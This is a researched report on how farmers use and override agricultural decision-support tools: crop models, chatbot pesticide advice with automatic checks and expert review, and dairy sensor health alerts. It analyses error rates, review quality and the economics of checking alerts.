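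Hochman, van Rees and colleagues (2009), in *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers*, acknowledge that Australian farmers and their advisers also mostly avoided the tools that scientists built for them. The team responded with Yield Prophet, an internet service that simulates the crop in a particular field through the season and lets the farmer compare options. They designed it for people who pick a good enough option and keep checking how it turns out, rather than searching for the best one.

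Tools like Yield Prophet often give no single recommendation to follow, so an adherence rate makes little sense. Falling use may not mean the tool has failed, because a farmer might run it for three seasons, learn how much water her soil holds, then cancel her subscription but keep using what she learned. Good figures on how many farmers do this are hard to find.

### Extra nitrogen as insurance

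Records comparing the recommended nitrogen rate with the rate the farmer applied are even scarcer than those for water. Indirect evidence suggests that farmers apply too much, as they did on average in the eight-state trials described earlier. Some of this could be error, but a farmer can also have a good reason to exceed a recommendation that is correct on average.

Suppose software recommends 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and a farmer considers adding another 40 kg. At the price used in those trials, the extra nitrogen costs about $35. It makes no difference in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, heavy spring rain washes nitrogen out of the soil, and she loses $250 worth of grain if she hasn't added the extra. Apart from the nitrogen price, these figures are invented.

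| Profit per hectare | Nine years in ten | One year in ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended rate | $300 | $50 | $275 |
| 40 kg more | $265 | $265 | $265 |

The recommendation earns $10 more on average, so it is the correct one for software that maximises average profit. But if the farmer has to repay $100 per hectare on a loan every year, she could lose the farm in a year that earns only $50. It is then reasonable for her to reject the recommendation and give up an average of $10 a year as insurance against that loss.

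Economists often describe this caution by assuming that people value the logarithm of their income, so losing half of it hurts equally whether they are rich or poor. A farmer with these preferences would be as happy with a certain $251 per hectare as with the gamble in the first row, because 0.9 × ln 300 + 0.1 × ln 50 = ln 251. She would therefore pay up to $49 for the extra nitrogen, although it saves her only $25 a year on average.

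She may also disagree with the software about the odds of a washout. If washouts came more often than about one year in seven ($35 ÷ $250 = 14%), the extra nitrogen would pay for itself on average, and applying it would make sense even if she were not cautious. She can learn the odds only slowly from experience. An average grower has about 40 seasons to try something different, according to the Nebraska Corn Board's *TAPS Where Nebraska Farmers Test New Practices Without the Risk*. With a one-in-ten risk, she should expect four washouts in 40 seasons and has a 35% chance of seeing none in her first ten.

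Ordinary crop insurance may not solve the problem. The policies available in the Nebraska contest covered between 65 and 85% of the expected yield or revenue, so a farmer who lost a tenth of her crop would receive no payout.

The argument depends on the extra input working in the bad year. If the bad year is a drought, the crop may be unable to use more nitrogen. The farmer then earns $265 in good years and $15 in the bad one, less than the recommended rate would earn in either case. In the Danish evaluation, many farmers wanted a slightly higher pesticide dose in case the treatment worked poorly, but an analysis of past trials found that higher doses did not make profits more certain and, if anything, made them less certain.

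Besides making money, though, the Danish farmers wanted to avoid extra work, an unacceptably poor harvest, and fields that hurt their professional pride. A weedy field beside the road can bother a farmer even when killing the last weeds costs more than it earns. Whether software should cater to this preference is a matter of opinion, but it should not treat the extra spraying as a miscalculation.

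### Telling the reasons apart

Human oversight is supposed to rely on local knowledge. *How artificial intelligence is changing on-farm agronomy and decision-making* (2026), an opinion piece in The Western Producer, lists the questions a farm still has to answer about a recommendation: whether the field is fit, whether the timing works, what happens if the weather turns, and whether the plan suits the rest of the rotation. A farmer who rejects a recommendation on one of these grounds may still accept the software's calculation.

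How a farmer departs from the advice over several seasons could suggest why. The table below is inferred from how each reason works, not taken from the findings of any of these studies.

| Reason | Likely pattern | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Departures in either direction, on particular fields | A way to enter the missing fact |
| Insurance | More than advised in most years | Advice that shows bad years as well as the average |
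| Lack of labour or equipment | Advice carried out late, or only up to a limit | Software that knows the limit |
| Distrust | The same practice as before, whatever the advice | Results from nearby fields |

A farmer who departs from the advice out of habit, or because she never read it, would look much like one who distrusts it. Someone would have to ask her why. Otherwise, a company might assume she distrusts the advice and spend money on explaining it, when her irrigation pivot is too slow and she needs a schedule it can deliver.

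### What a useful record would contain

Few studies record overrides together with their outcomes. A good record would include the recommendation as the farmer received it, whether she opened it, what she had planned beforehand, what she did and when, and her reason for any change. It would also include the result on a strip of the same field where she followed the advice.

Comparing farmers who override the advice with farmers who don't is a poor substitute for the strip, even though the strip is the expensive part. The Spanish farmers with drip irrigation kept closer to the detailed model's schedule, but they also had better equipment, so their crops might have done better whatever schedule they followed.

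Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose overriding improves profit by €20 per hectare on average, while the difference between the two strips typically varies by €100 from field to field. Researchers would need about 200 overridden fields for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A farmer who overrides the advice two or three times a year could not tell alone whether doing so helps.

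A contest like Nebraska's could do this more cheaply, because each team's plots cover less than half an acre (0.2 hectares) in total and university staff already do the work. The organisers could give the AI team a second set of plots and follow every recommendation there unchanged. Comparing the two sets would show how much the researchers' adjustments helped or hurt that season. Repeating the comparison for a few years, with a written reason for each change, would show which kinds of adjustment were worth making.

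## What do chatbots get wrong in farm advice, and do experts catch it?

In the Nebraska contest, researchers could adjust ChatGPT's recommendations before anyone carried them out, but a farmer who asks a chatbot what to spray usually has nobody to do that. Recent tests suggest that chatbots are weak on the details printed on pesticide labels, and that automatic checks can remove many of their errors. It is much less clear whether experts catch the rest, because the most detailed study of expert review did not independently establish which drafts were wrong.

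### How a language model arrives at a dose

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates which ones are likely to come next, based on the question, the answer so far and the patterns in its training text, and picks one. It produces a dose the same way, without looking up the product in a register or comparing the number with a label, unless a developer has connected it to software that can do so.

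Chatbots often give the right number, because their training text contains many correct labels. But it also contains labels from other countries, for other crops, or that manufacturers have since replaced. A model asked about maize in Ghana can therefore name a product that only Brazil has approved. It can also confuse two strengths of the same chemical. A farmer who wants to apply 15 grams of an active ingredient per hectare needs 300 ml of a product that contains 50 grams per litre, but only 150 ml of one that contains 100. If the model takes the 300 ml from a text about the weaker product, a farmer with the stronger one will apply a double dose. The waiting period before harvest can go wrong in the same way, since it depends on the crop and the country as well as the chemical.

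Older tests contain clear examples of wrong advice. WSU Small Grains, at Washington State University, asked ChatGPT how long to wait between applying the herbicide Zidua and planting grasses grown for seed, and marked its answer of four months as incorrect. When UC Weed Science (2024) asked how to control weedy rice in Californian rice fields, ChatGPT suggested penoxsulam and propanil. Farmers use both because they don't kill rice, so they also spare weedy rice, which is the same species.

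### Documents, registers and rule checks

Developers can give the model a better source than its training data through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and passes them to the model. If the collection holds only current national guidance, outdated and foreign labels are much less likely to affect the answer.

But the search can return the wrong passages. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advisory system that searches about 2,100 passages of Bangladeshi guidance. For 36.5% of 400 deliberately difficult questions, an ordinary search included a passage about the wrong crop in its top five results. A filter removed every such passage it could recognise, but its list of crop names was incomplete. The researchers checked the titles in 30 of the filtered lists and found that four still included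 passages about carrots, sweet potatoes or forest trees.

A chatbot can give wrong advice even when it has the relevant text. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested six models on crop treatments, once from memory and once with the government text that contained the answer. An answer counted as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the source. It counted as unsupported if it included chemical advice that was not in the source.

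| Model | Correct, from memory | Correct, with the text | Unsupported, from memory | Unsupported, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 51.7% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.7% | 54.1% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 49.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 35.6% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.3% | 41.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 1.7% | 5.5% |

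Most of the remaining answers left something out. Exact matching is a harsh standard because it counts a suitable chemical as unsupported if the text doesn't mention it. The models were also small or fairly old when the results appeared in June 2026. Still, the last two models surprisingly gave more unsupported advice with the text than without it, probably because their answers without it were mostly noncommittal.

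A pesticide register suits a database lookup better than a text search. The software can check whether the country has approved an active ingredient for a given crop and growth stage. This blocks recommendations of unregistered products, but not of a registered insecticide when the problem is a fungus.

Software can also check the model's draft. KrishokTech compares every dose with the retrieved passage and the permitted range, and deletes the sentence if they don't support the dose. Reza and colleagues inserted 118 wrong doses into existing answers, and the check removed 114 of them without rejecting any of 38 unaltered answers. Real errors may be harder to spot than inserted ones. Deleting a sentence could also leave a farmer with the name of a product but no dose.

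If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming the crop, KrishokTech asks which crop it is before starting its search. It used this safeguard, shown in the last row of the table below, for all 30 such questions in a set of 200 from farmers.

| Safeguard | Error it can prevent | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Advice taken from an old or foreign label | The passage covers another crop, or the model departs from it |
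| Register lookup | A product not approved for the crop | An approved product for the wrong pest |
| Dose and waiting-period rules | A number outside the permitted range | A permitted dose of something the crop doesn't need |
| Request for missing facts | Treatment for a crop the software guessed | Treatment for a disease the farmer misnamed |

### How often chatbots get agronomy wrong

There is no single error rate, largely because graders have measured different things. In *Battle of the Bots*, from the US weed-science network GROW, four extension scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and ExtensionBot, which draws on university extension material. They graded each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT did best with 60% of the possible points, an average of 1.8 per answer, which is just below "good". The others got between 51% and 56%. These percentages measure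 the quality of the answers, not the share that were correct.

Questions about herbicide labels were much harder. The three general chatbots scored 19–33% on them and ExtensionBot 43%, mostly because they left out conditions. For example, all four correctly answered that farmers can use clethodim against grasses in alfalfa, but none told the user to read the label. Other answers were wrong. DeepSeek recommended metribuzin for pigweed that resists atrazine, although both herbicides attack the same process in the plant and the weed may resist both. Michael Flessner, one of the testers, thought the poor results were partly due to outdated labels online, since only the label on the jug applies.

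Asking a chatbot the same question again does not reliably reveal errors. The weed scientists often got a different answer the second time, but a model can also give the same wrong answer almost every time. The Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation*, a promotional page for the organisation behind ExtensionBot, describes a 2025 study that asked three OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether five acres were enough for a cow and her calf. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, depending on the model and whether the question was about a dry county in Texas or a wetter one in Florida.

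Broader tests give mixed results. The best model scored 63.21% on the Chinese university exam questions in *AgriEval* (2025). In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated the answers of several models very highly, with no statistically significant differences among the models. Both results could be true, because an agronomist may give a high overall rating to an answer that omits the waiting period before harvest.

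Writing a fair test is also hard. The University of Illinois's Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) leads AI AgriBench, a public ranking of farm chatbots that uses questions drawn from extension publications. Experts reviewed 951 questions for it and kept only 416. The Extension Foundation reports that ExtensionBot came sixth of 27 in the first round, but that round did not score invented facts or missing sources. *AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Penn State Extension tried eight chatbots on ten questions about cucumbers and found some of the answers incomplete or misleading for particular regions, but it gives no error rates.

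None of these results is a good estimate of how well today's best chatbots perform. Stronger models probably reproduce more labels correctly, but no model's training data can include a ban that a government announced after training ended.

### The Ghana study

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that advises farmers in Ghana on crop pests and combines several of these safeguards with a human reviewer. A farmer reports a pest through an app, and the software looks up the relevant entries in a pesticide database. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, writes a draft. The same model, under separate instructions, then checks the draft for unregistered or regionally banned products and unsafe doses, and sends it back for rewriting if it finds any. A local extension officer approves or edits the result, and the system stores approved answers for reuse.

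The researchers ran 1,240 simulated pest reports through five versions of the software, using GPT-5.4 nano and then a small open model. A larger model, GPT-5.5 Pro, graded the answers, and an answer counted as compliant only if it satisfied every pesticide rule.

| Version | Compliance, GPT-5.4 nano | Compliance, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Document retrieval | 0.71 | 0.53 |
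| Database lookup | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Automatic critique and rewriting | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Full system, with reuse of approved answers | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Replacing document retrieval with a database lookup improved both models the most, which fits how registers work. In the full system with GPT-5.4 nano, about 74 of the 1,240 answers still broke at least one rule. No officer reviewed the simulated cases, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.94 measures only the software's performance, apart from any earlier approval of the stored answers.

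### Did the officers catch the errors?

The evidence on human review comes from 135 other reports, which officers generated and checked during training sessions. They passed 102 drafts unchanged, reworded 14 without changing the agronomic advice, and changed the other 19 in substance. These substantive changes involved the product or dose in 16 drafts, safety measures in nine, and field inspections or methods such as weeding in nine. Some drafts were changed in more than one way.

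Li and colleagues count the 116 accepted drafts as correct, which gives an accuracy of 85.9%. But officers may also accept a draft because they trust the system or can't tell whether the draft is right. Several of the 19 drafts they changed may have been vague rather than wrong, since the officers added a local brand name or an exact dilution, such as 30–40 ml per knapsack sprayer.

The study doesn't show how many errors the officers missed, because the researchers planted no known errors and report no independent check of the accepted drafts. Suppose all 19 changes did correct wrong drafts. If the officers caught 80% of the wrong drafts, there were about 24 and they missed five. If they caught half, there were 38 and they missed 19, or about one in six of the drafts they accepted. In the East African cassava test, trained extension officers diagnosed only 49% of leaf images correctly. Comparing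 a dose with a printed guide is easier than diagnosing a leaf image, but noticing that the app has named the wrong pest may be just as hard.

Training sessions are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because officers may be more careful when learning a new tool, or more inclined to accept its output. The 30 officers in the accompanying survey supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, though a few officers with very large numbers of farmers probably raise that average. If every farmer sent one report a season and each check took five minutes, an officer with the average load would spend about 123 hours a season checking reports, which would tend to arrive together during outbreaks.

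Fourteen of the 30 officers agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes or giving incorrect advice. The study describes this as officers noticing mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but the figure is the share of officers who had ever noticed a mistake, not the AI's error rate.

Of 36 farmers surveyed, 34 said they trusted the advice more when they knew an officer had checked it. That trust is useful if the check is good, but if the officer only glanced at the draft, his approval makes the farmer more likely to act on a mistake, and she remains legally responsible for following the label. Still, 24 of the 36 had previously bought sprays from a local shop without any advice, and imperfect review may be considerably better than that.

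### The automatic grader

The simulated results depend on the same officers, because the researchers tested the automatic grader against their decisions on the 135 reports. It flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had changed in substance and wrongly flagged two of the 116 they had accepted. The study gives the grader's accuracy as 91.9%, but these counts give

(16 + 114) ÷ 135 = 96.3%.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, comes to about 0.84 instead of the stated 0.77. Both corrections favour the grader, but they mean either the counts or the summary figures are wrong. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because a grader that never flagged anything would have scored 85.9%. The share of changed drafts the grader caught is more informative, but there were only 19 changed drafts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 94%.

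We can estimate how much the grader's known mistakes matter. If it catches 84.2% of violations and wrongly flags 1.7% of compliant answers, then

true share of violations = (flagged share − 1.7%) ÷ (84.2% − 1.7%).

After the correction, the model alone, which had 38% of its answers flagged, has a violation rate of 44%, or compliance of 0.56. The full system has compliance of 0.95. The improvement is slightly larger than it was before the correction.

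That calculation assumes the officers' decisions were right. If the officers and the grader both accept the same outdated dose, it counts their agreement as accuracy. The grader is also related to the model that wrote the drafts, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. And the officers and the grader were judging slightly different things, since an officer might add a brand name to a draft that broke no rule. A better test would compare the grader with specialists who checked each answer against the current register without seeing the grader's verdict.

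### When one approval serves many farmers

In the simulation, the system answered 739 of the 1,240 queries (59.6%) with a stored answer. It reuses one only if the crop, pest and growth-stage category all match. It then calculates

*s* = 0.6 × *g* + 0.4 × *t*,

where *g* measures how well the locations match and *t* how similar the descriptions of the damage are. The stored answer goes out if *s* is at least 0.83. When the locations match perfectly (*g* = 1), *t* needs to be only 0.575 on a scale where 1 means the same, so two rather different descriptions of damage can receive the same advice.

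Reuse seems to have helped compliance. If the 501 newly written answers complied 89% of the time, as in the version without reuse, the reused ones must have complied about 97% of the time to bring the total to 94%. But a compliant answer can still be wrong for the farmer's field. The score has no separate term for weather or date, although in the study's example the instructions for a new draft include three larvae per plant and rain within 24 hours. An answer approved in a dry week could lead the next farmer to spray just before a storm. If the app misidentifies the pest, it will retrieve an answer that an officer approved for a different problem.

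An error that officers miss can also be repeated, because the system reuses stored answers. If 16% of the stored answers were wrong, as in the case where officers caught half the errors, and the system reused wrong answers as often as right ones, about 120 of the 739 queries would have received bad advice. It is unclear whether an officer would have another chance to catch these errors, because the study describes the system as sending stored answers directly but also mentions presenting them to officers.

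Reuse does reduce the time that careful review takes per farmer. If a stored answer serves 20 farmers, an officer can spend ten minutes checking it and use only 30 seconds per farmer. It therefore probably makes sense to check stored answers more thoroughly than answers sent to only one farmer, perhaps with a second officer. The software could also check a stored answer against the current register before each use, which would catch products banned since the answer was approved. A record of who received which answer would let the service warn farmers when someone finds a mistake.

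The time that reuse would save in practice is uncertain. The 59.6% depends on how repetitive the simulated reports were, and real farmers may describe more varied problems. Lowering the 0.83 threshold would increase reuse, but in the researchers' tests it also reduced compliance.

### Other places for the expert

Some services have an expert review the model's advice before it reaches the farmer, but few have published evaluations of that review. Precision Development is building PaddyAI, which helps agronomists write personalised advice from their own crop calendars and guidance, but results on how well they catch its errors are hard to find. KrishokTech refers only certain questions to a person. For instance, a farmer who asks how to apply the highly toxic herbicide paraquat gets the number of a government call centre instead of an answer. This saves staff time, but the researchers did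 not measure the quality of the call centre's help.

Digital Green, whose Farmer.Chat service has handled more than 1.5 million queries in four countries, trains its model on answers that experts have corrected (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*). Nobody has to approve each new answer, so this approach can serve far more farmers than the Ghanaian one, but new mistakes reach farmers without an expert seeing them.

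Digital Green's review process has checks that the Ghana study lacked. Two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles serious disagreements. Another 10% of the queue is answers the team has already scored, which shows whether a reviewer's standards are drifting. Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on choices such as organic or chemical treatment, where local practice legitimately varies.

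It is still uncertain whether training and an added rewriting step reduce errors in pesticide advice. On 200 questions, Singh and colleagues found that the models' answers contradicted the experts' facts about six times before these changes and about three times after. A difference that small could easily be chance, and most of the models tested are now old.

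## What do dairy farmers do with automated health alerts?

Dairy monitoring systems send farmers alerts every day, and each one means another cow to find and examine. Records from Kentucky show that farmers believe far more alerts than they check. On seven Dutch farms, most of the alerts that farmers checked were true, but the farmers missed about three in four of the clinical mastitis cases on their alert lists. Ignoring an alert can be sensible, because checking takes time and most alerts are false. But trials in which staff examined the flagged cows suggest that checking more of them can be worthwhile, at least for cows that have just calved.

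### From a sensor to an alert

Collars and leg tags record a cow's movements, and software uses them to estimate how long she eats, lies down or chews the cud. Sick cows often eat and chew less, but healthy cows differ a lot from one another, so many systems compare each cow with her own recent behaviour. Penn State Extension's *Precision livestock farming dairy technologies* describes some systems whose baselines average a week or more of data and others that look for a change within two or three days. Some systems combine several measurements into one number. Giordano's *Use of rumination and activity monitoring for the identification* tested a neck tag whose software turns chewing time and activity into a daily health score from 0 to 100.

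Milking robots test the milk because no person is there to notice clots in it. An udder infection changes the salts in milk, which changes how well it conducts electricity. Robots measure this conductivity along with yield and colour, and some also count the body cells that inflammation releases into the milk. Each manufacturer has its own rule for an alert. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* (Bausewein, Mansfeld et al., 2022) lists the rules of four manufacturers. GEA's robot flags a cow if conductivity differs by at least 30% between the highest and lowest quarters of her udder, while Lemmer-Fullwood's flags a quarter whose conductivity differs by at least 35% from its ten-day average.

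Most automated health alerts come from fixed rules, not machine learning. They list cows that may have an udder problem but don't diagnose them, so the farmer has to find out which ones have clinical mastitis, an infection with visible changes in the milk or udder.

### Why rare disease produces so many false alarms

In a hypothetical herd of 2,000 cows, 20 are sick. The alert system has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of the sick cows and misses four. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 99 of the 1,980 healthy cows. Only 16 of the 115 alerts the farmer receives are true, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is about 14%.

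If *p* is the share of cows that are sick, the general formula is

positive predictive value = *p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Herd of 2,000 cows | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| Specificity of 99% | 16 | about 20 | about 45% |
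| 200 sick cows instead of 20 | 160 | 90 | 64% |

Detecting every sick cow would barely raise the share of alerts that are true, because healthy cows outnumber sick ones 99 to one. Still, if 14% of alerts are true, a farmer would have to examine only about seven flagged cows to find a sick one, compared with about 100 cows chosen at random.

The review *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010) puts the rate of clinical mastitis at about four in 10,000 milkings. An international standard for milking robots suggests a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity above 99%. The standard also calls for a short time window, and the review found no published detection model that met all of these demands. Even a robot that just reached the sensitivity and specificity figures would raise about 100 false alerts for every three true ones.

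*Discriminating between true-positive and false-positive clinical mastitis alerts from automatic milking systems*, by Steeneveld, van der Gaag and colleagues, reports a similar result from a Dutch research farm, where four robots raised 11,156 alerts in two years. The researchers could match only 159 of them (1.4%) to a recorded case. That is about 15 alerts a day and one matched case every four or five days. The share was this low even though the estimated specificity was 97.8%. The true share was probably higher, because staff did not check every alert and the researchers counted unchecked alerts as false.

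The Bavarian study avoided this problem because technicians examined every cow that the robots milked, whether or not a robot had flagged her. They visited 114 farms in 2019 and 2020 and found clinical mastitis in 3.4% of the 7,096 cows in the analysis. The last column of the table below comes from the study's counts.

| Robot manufacturer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
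| DeLaval | 61% | 89% | about 19% |
| GEA | 76% | 79% | about 11% |
| Lely | 78% | 86% | about 18% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 68% | 92% | about 17% |

Each of these sensitivities is based on only 37 to 78 sick cows, too few to rank the manufacturers. The specificities are more certain, and all four are well below 99%. The alerts look much better here than on the Dutch research farm, mainly because the technicians counted cows instead of milkings and recorded even mild cases.

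Some alerts that look like false alarms are also correct. A robot can detect subclinical mastitis, an infection with no visible signs, or a clinical case a day before the first clots appear. A farmer who checks the cow will see normal milk and conclude that the robot was wrong. Hogeveen and colleagues explain that developers can improve a system's score by counting alerts as correct within a longer period around each case. They found periods of up to 17 days, but a farmer would not consider an alert successful if it came two weeks before the case.

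### When a check pays

Let *V* be the positive predictive value, *B* the benefit of finding one sick cow and *C* the cost of one check. If the farmer checks 100 alerts, she pays 100 × *C* and finds 100 × *V* sick cows, which are worth 100 × *V* × *B*. Checking therefore pays when

*V* × *B* > *C*.

If a check takes ten minutes and the farmer's time is worth €30 an hour, each check costs €5 (*C*). In the hypothetical herd, where 14% of alerts are true, finding a sick cow has to be worth more than about €36 to justify checking every alert. If only 1.4% of alerts are true, it has to be worth more than about €350.

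*B* is smaller than the full cost of the disease because it covers only what the farmer gains by finding the sick cow now instead of later or never, and some cows recover without help. The farmer may also look at a sick cow and not recognise the illness. If she recognises 80% of cases, the €36 becomes €45.

Checking an alert takes less work in a milking parlour, where the cow is already standing in front of the milker. Hogeveen and colleagues point out that a farmer with a milking robot has to find the cow, fetch her and examine her somewhere in the barn, so he needs a system with fewer false alarms. Labour also affects whether the equipment is worth buying. Pfrombeck (2025) simulated the return on a sensor that sits in the cow's stomach and found that the return depended strongly on assumptions about changes in labour.

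The rule applies to each alert separately, so an average can mislead. Suppose the farmer in the invented case can sort her 115 alerts into 30 likely ones, of which ten are true, and 85 unlikely ones, of which six are true. If a find is worth €50 and a check costs €5, she should check an alert only when it has more than a 10% chance of being true. The average chance is 14%, which suggests checking every alert, but she should check only the likely ones because they have a 33% chance and the unlikely ones 7%.

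| What she checks | Sick cows found | Cost of checks | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 115 alerts | 16 of 20 | €575 | €225 |
| Only the 30 likely alerts | 10 of 20 | €150 | €350 |

The farmer earns more by ignoring 85 alerts, but half of the sick cows go unnoticed. Her calculation is correct for what it includes, but it leaves out the pain of the untreated cows. A farmer who counts that pain, or the risk of abnormal milk reaching the dairy, should check more alerts.

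### Kentucky farmers believed most alerts and checked few

*On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020) followed 1,171 cows on four commercial farms in Kentucky for a year from October 2015. Each cow wore a leg tag that measured steps and lying time, and a collar that measured eating time. The software used a fixed rule, raising an alert when any of these measures fell at least 30% below the cow's average for the previous ten days. It raised 24,012 alerts, most of them about eating or lying.

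Every day, the farmers received a list of alerts and sorted them. They believed 55% of the alerts and doubted 8%, but they went to look at the cow for only 21%. *Producer perception of precision dairy monitoring technology health alerts* shows that the 21% is part of the 55%. This earlier account of the project, by Eckelkamp and Bewley, has a slightly different total and breaks the alerts down by farm.

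| Response to alerts | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed, and checked the cow | 2% | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Believed, but did not check | 42% | 45% | 32% | 17% |
| Doubted | 4% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| No assessment recorded | 52% | 38% | 20% | 38% |

Disbelief explains little of this. The farmer on farm 1 doubted 4% of his alerts and checked 2%, while the one on farm 3 doubted five times as many and checked far more. Believing an alert meant only accepting that the cow's behaviour had really changed. The farmers' reasons for not checking included a change too small to worry about, hot or cold weather, a visit from the hoof trimmer, and a lack of time. A farmer who knows that the hoof trimmer came yesterday has information the software lacks, and is right not to check the cow. But if he skips the check only because he lacks time, the cow may well be sick.

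The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Some farmers may never have read those alerts. Others may have read them, or even checked the cow, without filling in the form.

The same doubt applies to the finding that farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely as the year went on. They may have learned that checks rarely found anything they could treat. But each farm received an average of 17 alerts a day, so farmers may instead have tired of sorting alerts for the researchers while still reading them. If they did stop checking alerts, they would have little chance to notice if later versions of the software produced better ones.

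Farmers checked more often on days with 20 alerts or fewer, which is one argument for limiting the number, but does not prove that a limit would help. A heatwave, for example, could change the behaviour of the whole herd and produce a long list of alerts that deserve little attention. Farmers also checked more often during the working week and for cows that had recently calved. Checking recently calved cows more often fits the rule above well, because disease is common in the weeks after calving, so an alert about one of these cows is more likely to be true.

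The farmers had good reason to be selective. In *Precision dairy technology-generated health alert accuracy and disease prediction*, Eckelkamp and Bewley compared the Kentucky alerts with the diseases that the farmers and the lead researcher recorded. Specificity ranged from 91 to 97%. Sensitivity ranged from 13 to 48%, depending on the disease and the time allowed between alert and diagnosis, so a farmer who checked every alert would still have missed more than half of the recorded disease.

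### Good choices that miss most cases

The Kentucky study measured how often farmers checked but not what they missed. *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013), by a colleague of Klaske Buma and Ruurd Jorritsma, describes a smaller Dutch study in which the two measured both. Researchers visited seven farms around one village, all with Lely robots, five times each over three weeks. They first asked the farmer what he had done about that day's mastitis alerts, then examined the milk of every cow on the alert list.

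| | Clinical mastitis | Subclinical mastitis | No mastitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New alerts | 30 | 47 | 150 | 227 |
| Repeated alerts | 9 | 81 | 104 | 194 |
| All alerts | 39 | 128 | 254 | 421 |

The farmers checked 15 of the 421 alerts (between 3 and 4%). Ten of the 15 (67%) were cases of clinical mastitis. They would have expected to find only one or two cases by checking 15 alerts at random, so they were choosing well. Clues such as clots on the milk filter, a sudden change in yield or a failed milking helped them decide which alerts to check.

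Yet they had missed 29 of the 39 clinical cases, or 74%. With only 15 checks, even a farmer who chose perfectly would have missed 24. The hit rate measures how well farmers chose which cows to check, but the share of cases they found also depends on how many cows they checked.

Whether the farmers should have checked more alerts depends on how many cases were among the ones they skipped. Those 406 alerts included 29 clinical cases, about 7%, so finding each extra case would have taken 14 checks on average and cost €70 at €5 a check. A farmer can't infer this figure from a high hit rate among the alerts he does check. He can learn it only by examining some cows he would normally leave alone.

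The farmers often skipped cows that had been on the list before. The table partly supports this choice, since 13% of new alerts were clinical cases, compared with 5% of repeated ones. But a farmer who skipped every repeat would miss nine of the 39 clinical cases, even if they checked every new alert.

With only fifteen checks, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 88%. The farmers were motivated volunteers, so others might check even less. Those in the study may also have found some of the missed cows later that day or week. But the researchers examined only cows on the list, so the 74% excludes any case for which the robot raised no alert.

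The colleague who described the study did not know how much harm the missed cases did. Some may have healed on their own, and treatment a few days later may work equally well. Most clinical cases are not severe, and only the severe ones need attention within hours. Milk quality is a clearer problem, because EU rules require farmers to keep visibly abnormal milk out of the tank. The seven farmers would have had to check an average of 12 cows a day to find every case on their lists.

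### What farmers report about their own checking

Farmers describe more diligent habits than the Dutch visits found. In 2021, Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues surveyed 47 Bavarian farmers whose herds had been in the accuracy study (*Survey on dairy farmers' management practices for and satisfaction with the detection*, 2023). Of these, 68% said they looked at the warning list twice a day, as official German guidance recommends. About 53% said they often checked a newly flagged cow within 12 hours, although the study's abstract gives 23%. Another 42% checked the cow only after four or more warnings in a row, and 57% agreed that they no longer checked "chronic" cows, which keep appearing on the list without visible signs.

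The farmers' answers about time suggest that they check flagged cows quickly. The typical herd had 65 cows, and at the rates in the accuracy study, a robot would flag between 6 and 15 at any one time. The farmers reported spending a median of ten minutes a day assessing the udder health of the whole herd in the barn. That leaves at most two minutes for each flagged cow, even if they looked at no others. They could glance at an udder in that time, but could hardly fetch every flagged cow and test her milk.

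Even so, about 68% of the farmers were satisfied with how well the robot detected clinical mastitis, although almost half thought it raised too many false alarms. Both opinions make sense, because a farmer can recognize a false alarm by checking the flagged cow but will find a missed case only by examining cows that the robot did not flag. Farmers' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the robot misses few cases. The 47 respondents may also have been unusually attentive, since they were volunteers who had already taken part in an udder health study.

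Swedish farmers seem to use robot data less directly. In a survey of 246 farmers and nine follow-up interviews, a common way to find cows with udder problems was to watch their behaviour, especially which cows were late for milking. Farmers fetched the late cows first thing in the morning and would notice a swollen udder on the way. This can work well for a cow that feels ill, but it will not find a subclinical infection in a cow that arrives on time. Farmers whose robots had a cell counter relied heavily on it.

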